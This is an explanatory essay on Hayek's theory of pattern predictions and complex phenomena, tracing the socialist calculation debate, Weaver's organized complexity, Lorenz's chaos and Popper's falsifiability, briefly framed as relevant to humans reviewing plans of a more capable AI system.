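# Hayek's pattern predictions, the theory of complex phenomena, and human review of superhuman plans

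## What was the socialist calculation debate?

Friedrich Hayek (1899–1992), an Austrian-born economist, argued that in complex orders such as markets, people can predict the general pattern that will form but not the particular events. The claim matters to anyone who must approve the plans of an AI system more capable than its overseers. Such a reviewer could not follow every step or foresee every effect, and would have to decide whether knowing a plan's general pattern from a description is enough to approve the plan.

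Hayek came to this position through the socialist calculation debate, which ran mainly from 1920 to the mid-1940s and concerned whether central planning could make sensible use of a country's resources. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he defined central planning as the direction of a whole economy by one authority according to a single plan. He pointed out that firms and households also plan, so the dispute was about who should do the planning. Earlier arguments over socialism had mostly concerned justice and whether people would work hard without private gain. In his introduction to *Collectivist Economic Planning* (1935), a volume of critical essays by Pierson, Mises and others, Hayek complained that both sides had skipped a prior question. They had not asked whether, even if everyone carried out the plan loyally, the planner would know what to tell them to do.

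### Mises and the missing prices

The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises posed that question most sharply in *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920), where he imagined a state that owns all the means of production. Its citizens still receive consumer goods and may trade them, perhaps one cigar for five cigarettes, and they may even use money. But the state also owns all the capital goods, the things people use to make other things, such as blast furnaces and coking coal. Because nobody buys or sells these goods, they never acquire a price.

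Mises granted that planners might know exactly what people want. They can see that 1,000 hectolitres of wine are better than 800, and they can decide whether they would rather have wine than oil. They run into trouble when they have to choose how to produce these goods. Mises gave the example of a new railway, which would make some transport cheaper but use up labour, iron, coal and machinery. In a market economy, the builder can value the savings and the inputs in money and compare the totals. Without prices, the planner has only quantities of different things, with no common unit for comparing them. The state can still order the railway, but it cannot tell whether the iron would have done more good somewhere else.

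Many socialists thought hours of labour could serve as a common unit. Mises answered with an example of two goods that each take ten hours of labour in all. The first needs eight hours of direct work and two units of a raw material that takes an hour per unit to produce. The second needs nine hours of direct work and one unit of the material. The two goods are equal in labour hours, but the first uses twice as much of the raw material, which ought to count against it if the material is scarce. Hours of labour also differ in quality. An hour of a surgeon's work is worth more than an hour of digging, but people find out how much more through a market, which the planner has abolished.

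Mises also considered letting the state's own branches trade with each other, with a "coal syndicate" selling to an "iron syndicate". He replied that a real price would form only if each syndicate owned what it sold, and that this would no longer be socialism. He offered little support for this beyond a later argument that salaried managers lack an owner's reasons to take care and to innovate. This is the least supported step in the essay, and his most capable critic attacked it.

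Mises made one exception, for a static economy in which the same events recur forever. Planners there could copy the last arrangement of the old market economy and repeat it. He thought this was possible only in theory, because no real economy is static and because socialism would itself change incomes and therefore demand. The exception shows that, in his argument, planners without prices are "groping in the dark" because conditions change. Hayek would rely on the same point 25 years later.

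### The reply from the equations

To answer Mises's challenge, economists could draw on existing theory, some of it older than the challenge. Theorists in the late nineteenth century had described a market economy as a set of simultaneous equations. The solution is an equilibrium, a set of prices and quantities at which everyone can carry out their plans and nobody has a reason to change them. The Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto counted the unknowns for a small case with trade but no production. If 100 people trade 700 goods, there are 70,000 quantities to find (how much of each good each person ends up with) and 699 prices, since prices are expressed in units of one of the goods, for a total of 70,699 unknowns.

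Enrico Barone, another Italian, did the count for an economy that also produces things, in an essay of 1908 that appears as an appendix in Pierson and colleagues. Take *m* final products, *n* productive services (kinds of labour, or the use of land and machines) and *n′* kinds of new capital goods. Barone found 3*m* + 2*n* + 2*n′* unknowns. On the other side he had:

- *m* + *n* + 1 equations for what households buy, use directly and save at given prices
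- *n* equations requiring that production and consumption together use exactly the services available
- 1 equation setting savings equal to spending on new capital
- *m* + *n′* equations for the costs of production
- *m* + *n′* − 1 equations setting prices equal to those costs

These add up to 3*m* + 2*n* + 2*n′* + 1, one too many, but one of them follows from the others, so the numbers match. Matching numbers do not guarantee that a solution exists, but they suggest that the problem is well posed.

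Barone then imagined a Ministry of Production solving the problem. The ministry starts with a somewhat arbitrary set of "equivalents", which are prices under another name, and sees what households would choose at those rates. Then it makes corrections. If a good's equivalent is above its cost, the community gains when the ministry makes more of it. The ministry stops when no further correction would raise collective welfare. At that point every equivalent equals the cost of production and every cost is as low as it can be, which gives the same equations as free competition.

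Barone was partly criticizing socialists who hoped to do without prices altogether. He argued that a state which treated the services of its land and machines as free would waste them. Jesús Huerta de Soto, an economist of the Austrian school that Mises and Hayek belonged to, argues in *The Unjustified Shift in the Debate Toward Statics* (2014) that this comparison between socialism and the market was first used to argue against socialists, who later adopted it themselves. The English economist H. D. Dickinson used it in a 1933 article on price formation in a socialist community. According to Hayek, Dickinson held that some sort of market would set the prices of consumer goods and basic resources such as labour, and the authority would calculate all the prices in between.

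This is a good answer to Mises's logical point. Values for capital goods can be derived from people's tastes, the available resources and the known techniques, even if those goods are never sold. Hayek admitted in 1935 that the procedure involved no contradiction. But it does require somebody to collect all those facts and solve the equations.

### Lange's board

The Polish economist Oskar Lange proposed a way to reach the solution without writing down the equations. In his scheme, set out in *On the Economic Theory of Socialism* (Lange 1936), people choose their jobs and spend their wages as they like. *Capitalism as socialism*, a Marxian reassessment of the debate, points out that there are therefore genuine markets for labour and consumer goods. Only capital goods lack a market, and a Central Planning Board announces their prices.

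Jacek Kochanowicz sets out the rules in his introduction to the 1990 edition of Mises. Managers of state enterprises must treat the board's prices as fixed, produce as cheaply as they can, and expand output until the cost of one more unit equals its price. The board raises the price of a good when there is a shortage and lowers it when there is a surplus.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the board sets the price of cement at 10 a tonne. Builders order 120,000 tonnes, but the cement works deliver only 100,000, because each extra tonne would cost them more than 10 to make. The board sees the queue and raises the price to 12.50. Some builders switch to brick or timber, and orders fall to 105,000. The works start up older kilns, which are worth running at the new price, and deliver 107,500. Unsold cement now piles up in the yards, so the board lowers the price slightly, and orders match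 deliveries at about 12.20. The board only has to look at the stocks to find this price, and never needs to know what the builders are building or how a kiln works.

Lange argued that a manager has to know the terms on which he can have one thing instead of another, and that a board can provide those terms as well as a market can. If so, Mises was wrong to think these terms could come only from exchange between owners. Abba Lerner, who worked along similar lines, reduced the matter to one principle in *Statics and Dynamics in Socialist Economics* (1937): a socialist economy achieves its ideal if it produces a good only when that good matters more than the alternative it displaces.

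Lange also claimed that socialism would have some advantages over capitalism. Incomes would be more equal because no one would earn income from capital, and long-term investment would no longer swing with passing opinions about the future. He thought he had won the argument, and suggested that the planning board put up a statue of Mises in its great hall, in gratitude for forcing socialists to take economic accounting seriously.

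### Hayek's answer, from computation to knowledge

Hayek had attacked ideas of this kind a year before Lange published. His closing essay in Pierson and colleagues is largely about the size of the planner's task. He argued that a planner who wants to do as well as a market cannot treat all machines of one type as alike, because a worn machine in the wrong town is worth less than a new one in the right place. Nearly every machine and batch of goods would have to be listed separately. The planner would also need the technical knowledge of all the country's engineers, and lists of what consumers would buy at every possible combination of prices. Hayek guessed that an advanced society had at least hundreds of thousands of goods, each with its own equation, and that the planner would have to solve all the equations again at every moment. He judged that nobody could solve them even once in a lifetime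 with the means available in 1935.

He discussed trial and error more briefly. He argued that a change in one price would require changes in hundreds of others, all by different amounts, and that the board would have to make these adjustments every day and every hour, as markets do.

The objection that planning requires too much calculation fails once computers are fast enough, as Lange argued in an essay published in 1967, after his death. But Hayek's 1935 essay also contains the start of a different argument. Hayek wrote that much of the technical knowledge in use is not "in existence" in ready-made form. Most of it is a way of thinking that lets an engineer find a solution when a new situation comes up. No planner can collect that solution in advance, because the engineer has not thought of it yet.

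Over the next ten years this second argument became the main one. In "Economics and Knowledge", an address of November 1936 reprinted in *L.S.E. Essays on Cost*, Hayek examined what economists assume about the knowledge of the people they study. He argued that a society is in equilibrium only if people's separate plans fit together, which requires people to have foreseen one another's actions correctly. A theorist who starts from equilibrium therefore assumes that everyone has already learned the relevant facts, but Hayek thought economists needed to explain how people learn them.

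Hayek answered Lange directly in 1940. According to Kochanowicz's summary in the introduction to Mises, he asked how the board would know whether its managers were obeying the rule to minimise costs. To check one manager, an inspector would have to work out what all the other ways of making the product would have cost. That would take a very large number of inspectors, and the managers might have reasons to cheat. The objection applies to the cement example, where I made up figures for what an extra tonne costs at each works and treated them as readily available.

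In a competitive market a firm often learns that it has been wasteful only when a rival undersells it.

By 1945 Hayek was willing to accept the planners' mathematics. If one mind had all the relevant facts, he wrote, the rest would be pure logic. Economists call these facts "data", Latin for "things given", and Hayek thought they had stopped asking who is given them. In a real society, knowledge of local and temporary circumstances is dispersed, meaning that it is spread across many people, none of whom has all of it. For example, a shipper who makes a living by filling half-empty steamers knows which ship has room this week, and someone on a factory floor knows that a machine is idle.

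These people could send reports to the centre, but Hayek saw two difficulties. Statisticians have to lump together things that differ in place and quality, and a decision may depend on those differences. Circumstances also keep changing, so only the people on the spot can act in time. A further obstacle is tacit knowledge, which people use in acting but cannot fully put into words. Hayek's 1945 essay does not use that term, but *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) includes tacit knowledge in its account of his argument. The shipper could report the empty hold if somebody asked in time, but a mechanic who can hear that an engine is about to fail might not be able to describe what he hears.

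Leaving decisions to people on the spot creates another problem, because they know little about the rest of the economy. Hayek's solution was the price system, which he illustrated with tin. If a new use for tin turns up somewhere in the world, or a source of supply disappears, tin becomes scarcer and its price rises. The users of tin do not need to know which happened. They use less of it, and some switch to substitutes, whose prices rise in turn, so users of those substitutes economise as well. Tens of thousands of people move in the right direction, though perhaps only a handful know the cause. Hayek compared them to an engineer who watches the hands of a few dials, but he did not claim that their adjustments were perfect.

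Lange could have accepted nearly all of this. His managers watch prices too, and his cement buyers need to know as little as Hayek's users of tin. The example is a stronger argument for using prices than for letting markets, rather than a board, set them. In Hayek's example, a few people learn of the new demand and act on it at once, and their buying pushes up the price. Under Lange's rules, the price stays the same until the board notices a shortage. Tin is also an easy case for the board, because one tonne is much like another. The board couldn't set a sensible price for a second-hand machine in a particular shed without sending someone to look at it. How much a country would lose in these ways is an empirical question, and neither man had figures for it.

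### Who won?

For decades most economists thought that Lange had won the debate. Austrian economists say the opposite. Huerta de Soto stresses in *Oskar Lange and the Competitive Solution* (2014) that socialists had once promised to replace competition with something more rational but ended up recommending it, which Mises took as a surrender. Boettke, Candela and Truitt (2024) also begin with Mises, and treat the debate as a century long and still relevant.

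Part of the disagreement is about what was being debated. Mises won the argument against the old socialist hope of running an industrial economy with no prices at all, and Lange more or less conceded this when he proposed a statue of Mises. Lange had a serious reply to the stricter claim that only private owners can generate usable prices for capital goods. Hayek's argument about knowledge was hardly debated in those years. Kowalik (1987), in *Oskar Lange's Lectures on the Economic Operation of a Socialist Society*, notes that Lange wrote practically nothing on the theory of socialism between 1938 and 1947.

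Many writers have since treated the collapse of the Soviet bloc as settling the debate. Yuri Maltsev, a former Soviet economist, writes in his foreword to Mises that the Soviet government set 22 million prices and that the result was chaos and shortages. This is good evidence against planning by command but much weaker evidence against Lange's scheme, which Soviet planners never tried because they allocated goods by order. In 1935 Hayek expected that production would continue, with some industries overbuilt, and that output would be lower than a market could have achieved in similar circumstances. He did not predict a collapse. His prediction about output is hard to test because it compares a planned economy with a market economy that does not exist.

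Historians also disagree about whether Hayek was developing Mises's case or quietly retreating from it. Both readings have some support in the texts. Hayek conceded that a solution was logically possible, which sounds like a retreat from Mises's claim that it was impossible. But Mises had already based his case on change, and Hayek's account of local knowledge explains why change is so hard for a planner to handle.

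The argument about knowledge created a problem for Hayek because it applies to economists as well as planners. According to Scheall (2014), *A Hayekian Explanation of Hayek's "Epistemic Turn"*, Hayek came to believe that a full explanation requires both a theory that identifies which circumstances matter and information about those circumstances in the case at hand. If nobody can collect the facts for a whole economy, an economist with an excellent theory may still be unable to predict the price of tin next March.

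Yet in his own example, Hayek predicted that when tin becomes scarce, its users will economise, and the effects will spread to the substitutes for tin and then to the substitutes for those. He could predict this without knowing who the users were or what they would buy instead. He later called such statements pattern predictions, and he had to show that a science that could offer little else was still predictive.

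## What is a pattern prediction?

A pattern prediction is a prediction that a certain kind of order will form, without specifying its individual elements. Hayek's forecast about tin is an example. He developed the general idea in "Degrees of Explanation" (1955), "The Theory of Complex Phenomena" (written in 1961 and published in 1964), and "The Pretence of Knowledge" (1974), his Nobel Memorial Prize lecture in economics.

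The 1964 essay gives an everyday example. Suppose Hayek tells a visitor that the rug in his study has a pattern of diamonds and meanders, without mentioning the diamonds' size, colours or arrangement. The visitor can still look at the rug and see whether Hayek was right. Many different rugs would fit the description, but a striped one would not.

Some people would hesitate to call this a prediction. Hayek thought ordinary usage was too strict, as he argued in a 1955 passage that the economics blog Cafe Hayek (2017) reprints. Everyone would call it a prediction if an astronomer gave the exact second at which the moon will be full tomorrow, but people are less willing to use the word if she says only that the moon will not be full tomorrow. Hayek considered this a difference of degree, since both statements rule something out for a given time and place. The vaguer kind can also be more useful.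 For example, a traveller would usually gain more from learning that there is no water on the route than from learning an exact fact about it.

In his Nobel lecture, Hayek gave the example of a ball game between a few players of about equal skill. A spectator who knew how alert each player was at every moment, what each one saw, and the state of everyone's heart, lungs and muscles could probably predict the result. Nobody can collect those facts, so nobody can predict the result scientifically. But a spectator who knows the rules of various games will soon recognise which one is being played and know what kinds of action to expect. At a tennis match, for instance, she can be confident that the players will keep hitting the ball over the net rather than carry it.

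Hayek's ball game example helps show that the limit he had in mind comes from missing information. The facts would probably be enough to predict the score, but no spectator has them, so how much anyone can predict depends on which facts they can gather. Lovasz (2023), in *F. A. Hayek, Complexity Pioneer*, reads Hayek as holding that social systems are indeterministic, meaning that their outcomes are not fixed in advance even in principle, but Hayek's argument needs a much weaker assumption than that.

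Hayek called pattern predictions a "second best", and in 1955 he suggested that "orientation" might be a better word than "prediction" for what they provide. He still preferred them to exact forecasts that were likely to be false.

### Theories with blanks in them

Hayek had long held that a full prediction needs both a theory and the particular facts of the case. In 1964 he put this in mathematical terms. The equation *x*² + *y*² = *r*² describes every circle around a fixed point, and replacing *r* with 3 leaves only one circle. Hayek thought of a theory as an equation of this kind, or a set of them, that defines a class of patterns. The data are the numbers that replace the letters and select one member of the class.

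In much of physics, researchers can measure the values of an equation's variables, so they use the equation to calculate a particular answer. In other fields they can't get those values, and the equation itself, with its variables unspecified, is the final result. Hayek called such a theory "algebraic".

Hayek's main example was the set of equations for a whole market economy that the French economist Léon Walras devised in the 1870s. Anyone who could fill in all the blanks could calculate the price and quantity of every good, but Hayek denied that anyone could learn all the facts needed to do so. He often noted that the founders of the theory agreed with him. Pareto wrote that the equations could not be meant for calculating prices, because it would be "absurd" to suppose that anyone could ascertain all the data. Hayek traced the idea back to the Spanish schoolmen of the sixteenth century,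 who held that the "mathematical price" of a thing depended on so many circumstances that only God could know it.

By 1974, Hayek no longer worried about the labour of computation, because he thought modern computers should make it easy to put the data into the formulae and derive a prediction. The hard part was gathering the facts, and he thought science had little to contribute to that.

Hayek still thought the equations were useful, because algebra lets economists describe the general character of a pattern whose numbers they do not know. Without it, he thought, they could hardly have understood how the prices of different goods depend on one another. He objected to colleagues who went on to look for the numbers and treated what they found as constants.

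An account of this kind gives what Hayek called an explanation of the principle. It describes the mechanism that produces a kind of outcome, but doesn't include the facts needed to derive a particular outcome. Hayek's favourite example outside economics was the theory of evolution. Fiori (2009), in *Hayek's Theory on Complexity and Knowledge*, finds the idea already in essays Hayek published between 1942 and 1944, which contrast the astronomer, who wants to know every element of the universe, with the student of society, who can hope to know only the types of element that make up society.

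Explanations of the principle and pattern predictions rest on the same knowledge. Scheall (2015) notes in *Lesser Degrees of Explanation* that Hayek regarded explanation and prediction as two aspects of the same thing. Someone who understands why scarcity spreads from tin to its substitutes can explain last year's prices or predict what sort of thing will happen next year. *Hypothetical Pattern Explanations in Economic Science* (2018) relates Hayek's idea to recent philosophy of science, which distinguishes a model that is explanatory from one that explains a specific event. A model of how queues form can help a shopkeeper understand queues, even if it can't explain why the queue at the second till was so long on Tuesday.

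### A tax on one good

A market with a single good is enough to show how much someone can work out while the blanks are still empty. Let *P* be the price that buyers pay and *Q* the quantity they want:

*Q* = *a* − *bP*

Here *b* measures how strongly buyers respond to the price: when the price goes up by 1, they buy *b* fewer units. The government now charges sellers a tax of *t* on every unit, so sellers keep only *P* − *t*. They supply:

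*Q* = *c* + *d*(*P* − *t*)

The letter *d* measures how strongly sellers respond to what they keep. The market settles where buyers want exactly what sellers supply, which means that *a* − *bP* = *c* + *d*(*P* − *t*). Solving for the price gives:

*P* = (*a* − *c* + *dt*) / (*b* + *d*)

Without the tax, the price would be (*a* − *c*) / (*b* + *d*). The tax therefore raises the buyers' price by *dt* / (*b* + *d*).

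Now take two markets, with invented figures. In both, *a* is 30, *c* is 0 and the tax is 3.

| | Buyers respond more (*b* = 2, *d* = 1) | Sellers respond more (*b* = 1, *d* = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Price before the tax | 10 | 10 |
| Buyers' price after the tax | 11 | 12 |
| What sellers keep after the tax | 8 | 9 |
| Quantity before the tax | 10 | 20 |
| Quantity after the tax | 8 | 18 |

The price starts at 10 in both markets, and the tax is the same. But the tax costs buyers 1 per unit where they can easily go without the good, and 2 where they can't. An economist who does not know *b* and *d* cannot tell which will happen.

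She can still say a good deal without measuring anything. If *b* and *d* are both positive, the fraction *d* / (*b* + *d*) lies between 0 and 1, so the buyers' price must rise by more than 0 and less than 3. Sellers will keep less than before, and people will trade less of the good. She can therefore tell a minister that sellers will not be able to pass on the whole tax.

She can narrow the range without a figure for either *b* or *d*. Suppose she learns only that buyers respond more strongly than sellers, so that *b* is larger than *d*. The rise must then be less than 1.5, which is half the tax. Scheall describes this kind of progress with a scale of "predictive degree", which runs from 0 for a statement that rules nothing out to 1 for a prediction that rules out every possible event except one. A complete theory with no data falls somewhere in between, and moves towards 1 as the data come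 in.

Scheall's more important point is that the theory itself may be wrong or incomplete. Hayek usually wrote as if only the data were missing, which Scheall calls the "data problem". Scheall adds a "theory problem", which is that people may have left out something that matters or misunderstood how the parts connect. For example, the tax equations assume that there are many sellers and that none of them can set the price. Suppose there is really only one seller. With some kinds of demand, a monopolist earns most by charging twice his cost per unit, whatever that cost is. A tax of 3 adds 3 to his cost, so he raises the price by 6. This is far outside the range that the economist gave the minister, and the economist could not have found the error by estimating *b* and *d* better. When data are missing, the economist has to accept a wide range, but if she is wrong about the mechanism, the range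 may not contain the true answer.

Scheall also asks whether it is better to have a more complete theory with little data or a less complete theory with more data. He finds no general answer, because it depends on which parts of the theory and which facts matter most in each case, and people may not know which those are.

The example also helps explain a postscript that Hayek added to later printings of the 1964 essay, in which he argued that the usual idea of a scientific law fits complex phenomena badly. "A tax of 3 raises the price by 1" looks like a law, and it is true as long as *b* is 2 and *d* is 1. If a good substitute comes on the market, buyers become more responsive and the same tax raises the price by a different amount, but the equations still hold.

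The economist here knows somewhat less than a real one might. Economists often estimate how buyers and sellers of a single good respond to its price, and Hayek accepted that such figures could describe a particular situation. But he doubted that the figures would stay constant, and he thought nobody could collect them for every good at once.

### Why averages are not enough

Insurance companies also know very little about individuals, but they predict extremely well by using averages in place of the missing facts. Hayek took his explanation of why economists cannot do the same from Warren Weaver, an American mathematician at the Rockefeller Foundation.

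Weaver (1948), in *Science and Complexity*, used billiard balls as an example. Nineteenth-century physicists could calculate the path of one ball and, with surprisingly more difficulty, the paths of two or three. He called this a problem of simplicity. With ten or fifteen balls, the calculation becomes unmanageable. With millions of balls on a huge table, it becomes easier again, provided the question isn't about a particular ball. A physicist can calculate how many balls will hit a stretch of rail each second, or how far a ball will travel on average between collisions.

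Weaver called this disorganized complexity, and the averages depend on the disorder. If someone lined the balls up along one rail and sent them all off in parallel, they would never hit one another, and the usual averages would be wrong. Life insurance depends on the same kind of disorder. The company can't predict when any one customer will die, but deaths are scattered enough for it to know roughly how many there will be.

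Weaver saw a large region between the single ball and the millions of balls that science had hardly touched, which he called organized complexity. It covers systems whose behaviour depends on how their different elements are connected, so averages do not capture it. He asked, for example, why one substance is a poison while another, with the same atoms in a mirror-image arrangement, is harmless. Counting the atoms cannot answer this, because the count is the same for both. Weaver also included the price of wheat and the question of how to stabilise a currency.

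Hayek agreed, and an invented example shows why connections matter so much in an economy. Two towns each have ten bakeries and ten mills. Every mill makes enough flour for all ten bakeries and sells the surplus outside the town. In the first town, each bakery buys from a different mill. In the second, all ten buy from the same mill. Both towns produce the same amount of flour and sell the same amounts to bakeries and to outside buyers. If a fire destroys one mill at random, it leaves an average of one bakery without flour in either town. But in the first town it always stops exactly one bakery, while in the second it stops either none or all ten. To predict whether a town will have bread the next day, someone has to know which bakeries buy from which mills.

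A statistician who found out who buys from whom would be gathering information about the structure, which is what Hayek said people needed. He objected to methods that treat the elements, in words that Fiori quotes, "as if they were not systematically connected".

In the 1964 essay, Hayek took this further with a thought experiment in which computers are natural objects that people find in large numbers and whose behavior they want to predict. He argued that people would never succeed unless they knew the mathematics built into the machines, and that no amount of statistics about inputs and outputs would bring them any closer.

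Suppose one of these machines lights up whenever someone enters a prime number, a number divisible only by 1 and itself. An observer who tries every number up to 1,000 will see the light come on 168 times. She can then correctly predict that it will come on for fewer than a fifth of the next few hundred numbers, but she can't say what it will do for 1,009. Once she guesses that the machine is testing for primes, she can predict every case. Moldoveanu's introduction to a reprint of *The Theory of Complex Phenomena* adds that someone who has seen a computer's code also starts to describe the machine in terms of procedures instead of electrical charges. The new description gives her new hypotheses to test with statistics.

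Hayek was too confident when he said that no amount of input and output would help. Neural networks, which are programs that adjust themselves to fit many examples, can learn rules of arithmetic from questions and answers alone. Hayek could reply that a network that gets new cases right must have learned something like the rule inside the machine, so knowledge of structure was needed after all. That seems fair, but he would then be conceding that this knowledge can come from correlations, which he had denied. People with such a network may also be able to predict what the machine will do without being able to state the theory themselves.

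Weaver was much more hopeful than Hayek. He wanted science to learn to handle organized complexity within 50 years, and he hoped that the new electronic computers would help, along with "mixed teams" like those of the Second World War, in which mathematicians and engineers had worked with physiologists, psychologists and others. Some of these teams had studied how to get convoys across the Atlantic, including whether the convoys should be large or small and whether they should zigzag or sail fast in a straight line. Weaver reported that such teams got useful answers.

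Hayek adopted the categories but did not share the optimism. In a 1961 lecture at the University of Virginia, which Cafe Hayek quotes, he said that the aims of economic theory must stay modest because of what it studies, not because the discipline is young. At the start of the 1955 article, he had similarly doubted that the methods of physics would suit every other science.

They differed more in mood than in substance. A team can have good reasons to prefer large convoys without knowing which ship the next submarine will hit. This is knowledge of which kinds of plan tend to produce which kinds of result, and Hayek never denied that people could have it.

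### How many elements does a pattern need?

If some phenomena allow only pattern predictions because they are complex, it would help to be able to measure complexity. Hayek proposed a measure in 1964. He defined the complexity of a kind of pattern as the smallest number of elements an instance needs to show all the pattern's characteristic features. Competition, an example from his Nobel lecture, produces its typical results only among a fairly large number of people, so a model with two traders will not show them.

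Hayek measured complexity by how many variables a theory needs to explain something, so a boulder can be less complex than a city even though it contains far more atoms than the city contains people. A physicist needs a formula with only a few variables to work out how the boulder falls. By this test, Hayek thought, complexity clearly increases from lifeless things to living ones and on to societies. In 1982 he stated the test more briefly as the number of variables that an explanatory theory must contain.

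Fiori points out that Hayek did not separate two ideas of complexity, one about the number of variables and the other about how they are connected. When Hayek needed a measure, he used the number. But very elementary structures can have many variables, and the variables in simple systems are connected too. The number alone doesn't explain why a new pattern appears when the parts come together. Weaver had been more careful. He accepted that problems of organized complexity often involve many variables, but he thought their organization set them apart.

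The number of relevant variables also depends on the level of detail at which someone analyses a system, as Fiori argues using the work of Herbert Simon, an American economist and computer scientist. The market for wheat has millions of variables if an economist describes every farm and household, but only a handful if she draws one demand curve and one supply curve and asks about a tax. The market is therefore complex for someone who wants to know what a certain farmer will plant, but fairly simple for someone who wants to know whether the tax will raise the price. Hayek's phrase "characteristic features" doesn't make clear that somebody has to choose which features count.

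This weakens the measure more than the theory. Hayek's main claim was that people can often know some properties of an outcome and not others, and that claim doesn't require a single number for how complex a market is.

### Later complexity science

Scientists have since built a field around complex systems, and much of it resembles Hayek's ideas. The economist Brian Arthur, whom Fiori quotes, describes its theme as elements that interact to produce a pattern and then react to that pattern. The users of tin do this, since their purchases set the price and they then adjust to it. Arthur's description does not mention the number of elements. Lovasz cites a view that Hayek's 1955 account of complexity closely matches current ones, in which many elements affect one another through feedback and early accidents can shape what happens later.

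That last feature is harder to reconcile with Hayek's confidence that the market order generally makes good use of people's knowledge. Fiori mentions the criticism that an economy can get locked into a technology because it caught on early, even if a better one was available. An economist could predict that kind of lock-in as a pattern, even though the outcome would be bad. Hayek's confidence in the market is a separate claim, which the theory of pattern prediction does not support.

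Some of Hayek's followers are more skeptical of simplified models than he was. Weimer (2020), in *Complex Phenomena and the Superior Power of Negative Rules of Order*, starts from the mathematician John von Neumann's conjecture that the simplest adequate model of a complex system is the system itself. On this view, simplified models do not help anyone understand such a system. Weimer turns to negative rules, which limit what can happen without listing what must. The conjecture may well be true for someone who wants every detail of a market, but it seems too strong as a claim about all understanding. Two short equations, far simpler than a market, were enough to show that buyers would pay part of the tax but not all of it.

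The closest parallel comes from physics. In 1963, two years after Hayek wrote his essay, the American meteorologist Edward Lorenz published a study of equations whose solutions eventually become very different, however close together they start. Since nobody can measure a starting point perfectly, nobody can forecast such a system in detail for long.

Lorenz's equations have only three variables, so by Hayek's measure they describe something simple. Yet people who study them can make only pattern predictions. Counting variables, as Hayek did, therefore fails to identify some small systems that can't be forecast in detail.

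Lorenz's model describes a layer of fluid warmed from below. The fluid stays still under gentle heating and turns over in steady rolls under stronger heating. If the heating is stronger still, the rolls can reverse direction at irregular times. A researcher can predict which of these regimes will occur, but not when the rolls will reverse. Moldoveanu sees this as an example of what Hayek recommended, since chaos theorists predict kinds of behaviour rather than single events.

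He adds the qualification that researchers can often turn a prediction about a pattern into a prediction about a number, such as the point at which orderly behaviour gives way to disorder. In Lorenz's model, with the usual values for the other settings, the steady rolls become unstable when the heating parameter passes about 24.74. Anyone with a computer can check that figure as strictly as an astronomer checks the time of a full moon, even though nobody can predict which way the rolls will turn after a few hundred reversals.

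## Can a pattern prediction be proved wrong?

A threshold of 24.74 is easy to check, but most of Hayek's predictions about markets contain no numbers, and a vague enough statement is consistent with any outcome. Hayek knew this, and he drew his defence from his friend Karl Popper, a philosopher of science.

Popper argued in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934) that no number of observations can prove a general theory true, but a conflicting observation can count against it. He therefore asked what a theory rules out. "It will rain tomorrow or it will not" rules out nothing, so it is useless as a forecast. "It will rain tomorrow" rules out a dry day, and "it will rain tomorrow between two and three" rules out much more. Popper called the amount a theory rules out its empirical content.

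Hayek judged predictions by the same standard, and he applied it to even the weakest ones in the 1955 passage about the full moon, which DBx's *Quotation of the Day…* reprints on the blog Cafe Hayek. Hayek wrote that someone who says only that x or y or z will happen has made a prediction, and so has someone who excludes a single conceivable event, because even that statement may prove false.

Hayek's main example in 1964 was evolution by natural selection. Biologists cannot use Darwin's theory to predict which species will exist in a million years, but they would have to give it up if horses began to give birth to foals with wings. He thought people underrate how much the theory rules out because they seldom imagine the endless variety of creatures that will not appear.

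The winged foal is a weak test, though. Horse breeders did not expect one before Darwin either, so its absence is no reason to prefer Darwin's theory to an older one. Hayek's other example is better. He said the theory would also fail if people cut a hind paw off dogs for several generations and puppies were then born without it. Many nineteenth-century naturalists did believe that offspring could inherit injuries. The German biologist August Weismann tested the idea in the 1880s by cutting the tails off mice for five generations, and all 901 of their young had normal tails. Strictly speaking, that result bears on a theory of heredity, which is separate from the theory of natural selection, although natural selection depends on heredity.

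### Measuring what a pattern forbids

Information theory can measure how much a prediction rules out. If 1,000 outcomes are equally likely, a prediction that leaves *n* of them possible carries log₂(1,000/*n*) bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

| Outcomes left | Share forbidden | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| 999 | 0.1% | 0.0014 |
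| 500 | 50% | 1 |
| 250 | 75% | 2 |
| 1 | 99.9% | 9.97 |

If 1,000 outcomes are possible, a pattern that leaves 250 of them rules out three quarters. That is only 2 bits of information, and identifying the exact outcome would take about 8 more. Hayek said that a statement excluding one event in 1,000 counts as a prediction, but such a statement is hardly worth making.

The number of bits in a prediction does not show how useful it is. If one route in four is dry, learning that a particular route has no water carries 2 bits. A list of every bird along the way would carry far more, but it might not help Hayek's traveller find water. DBx applies Hayek's point about negative predictions to economists, whose most important practical job, on this view, is to warn the public that governments cannot achieve much of what people expect of them. "This policy will have unintended consequences" rules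 out almost nothing. A warning has content only if the economist names a result that will not happen, such as sellers passing on the full tax.

Scheall's scale from 0 to 1 measures the same thing more loosely. In *Lesser Degrees of Explanation*, he removes the parts of a complete theory one at a time to show how gaps lower its score. A theory that covers tin and omits glass jars still implies that tin will become more expensive, but no longer implies anything about jars. Scheall calls the result a partial pattern prediction. Removing enough parts leaves a theory that rules out nothing.

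An example shows why Scheall could not say in general whether a complete theory with little data rules out more than a partial theory with a lot. Ten markets each have 1,000 equally likely prices next year, half of them above today's price. One economist predicts that prices will rise in all ten markets. Her prediction halves the possibilities ten times, so it scores 10 bits. Another economist predicts the exact price in one market and says nothing about the other nine, which scores 9.97 bits. If there were only nine markets, his score would be higher than hers. If someone rounded the prices so that each market had only 100 possible ones, his score would fall to 6.6 bits while hers stayed at 10. The ranking depends on the number of markets and on how finely prices are rounded, and neither has much to do with which economist understands more.

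Popper saw this difficulty and thought the safest comparison is between two theories where one rules out everything the other does, and more. "Prices will rise in all ten markets" rules out more than "prices will rise in the first five". The two economists' forecasts can't be compared this way, because each rules out cases that the other allows.

### Models of how something could happen

Some theories rule out nothing about the actual world until someone adds a further claim. *Hypothetical Pattern Explanations in Economic Science* discusses such models, which are common in biology and economics. They are highly idealized and explain a pattern that recurs across systems with different small-scale details. Its author, D. Wade Hands, reads Hayek's arguments about patterns as essentially a case for these models.

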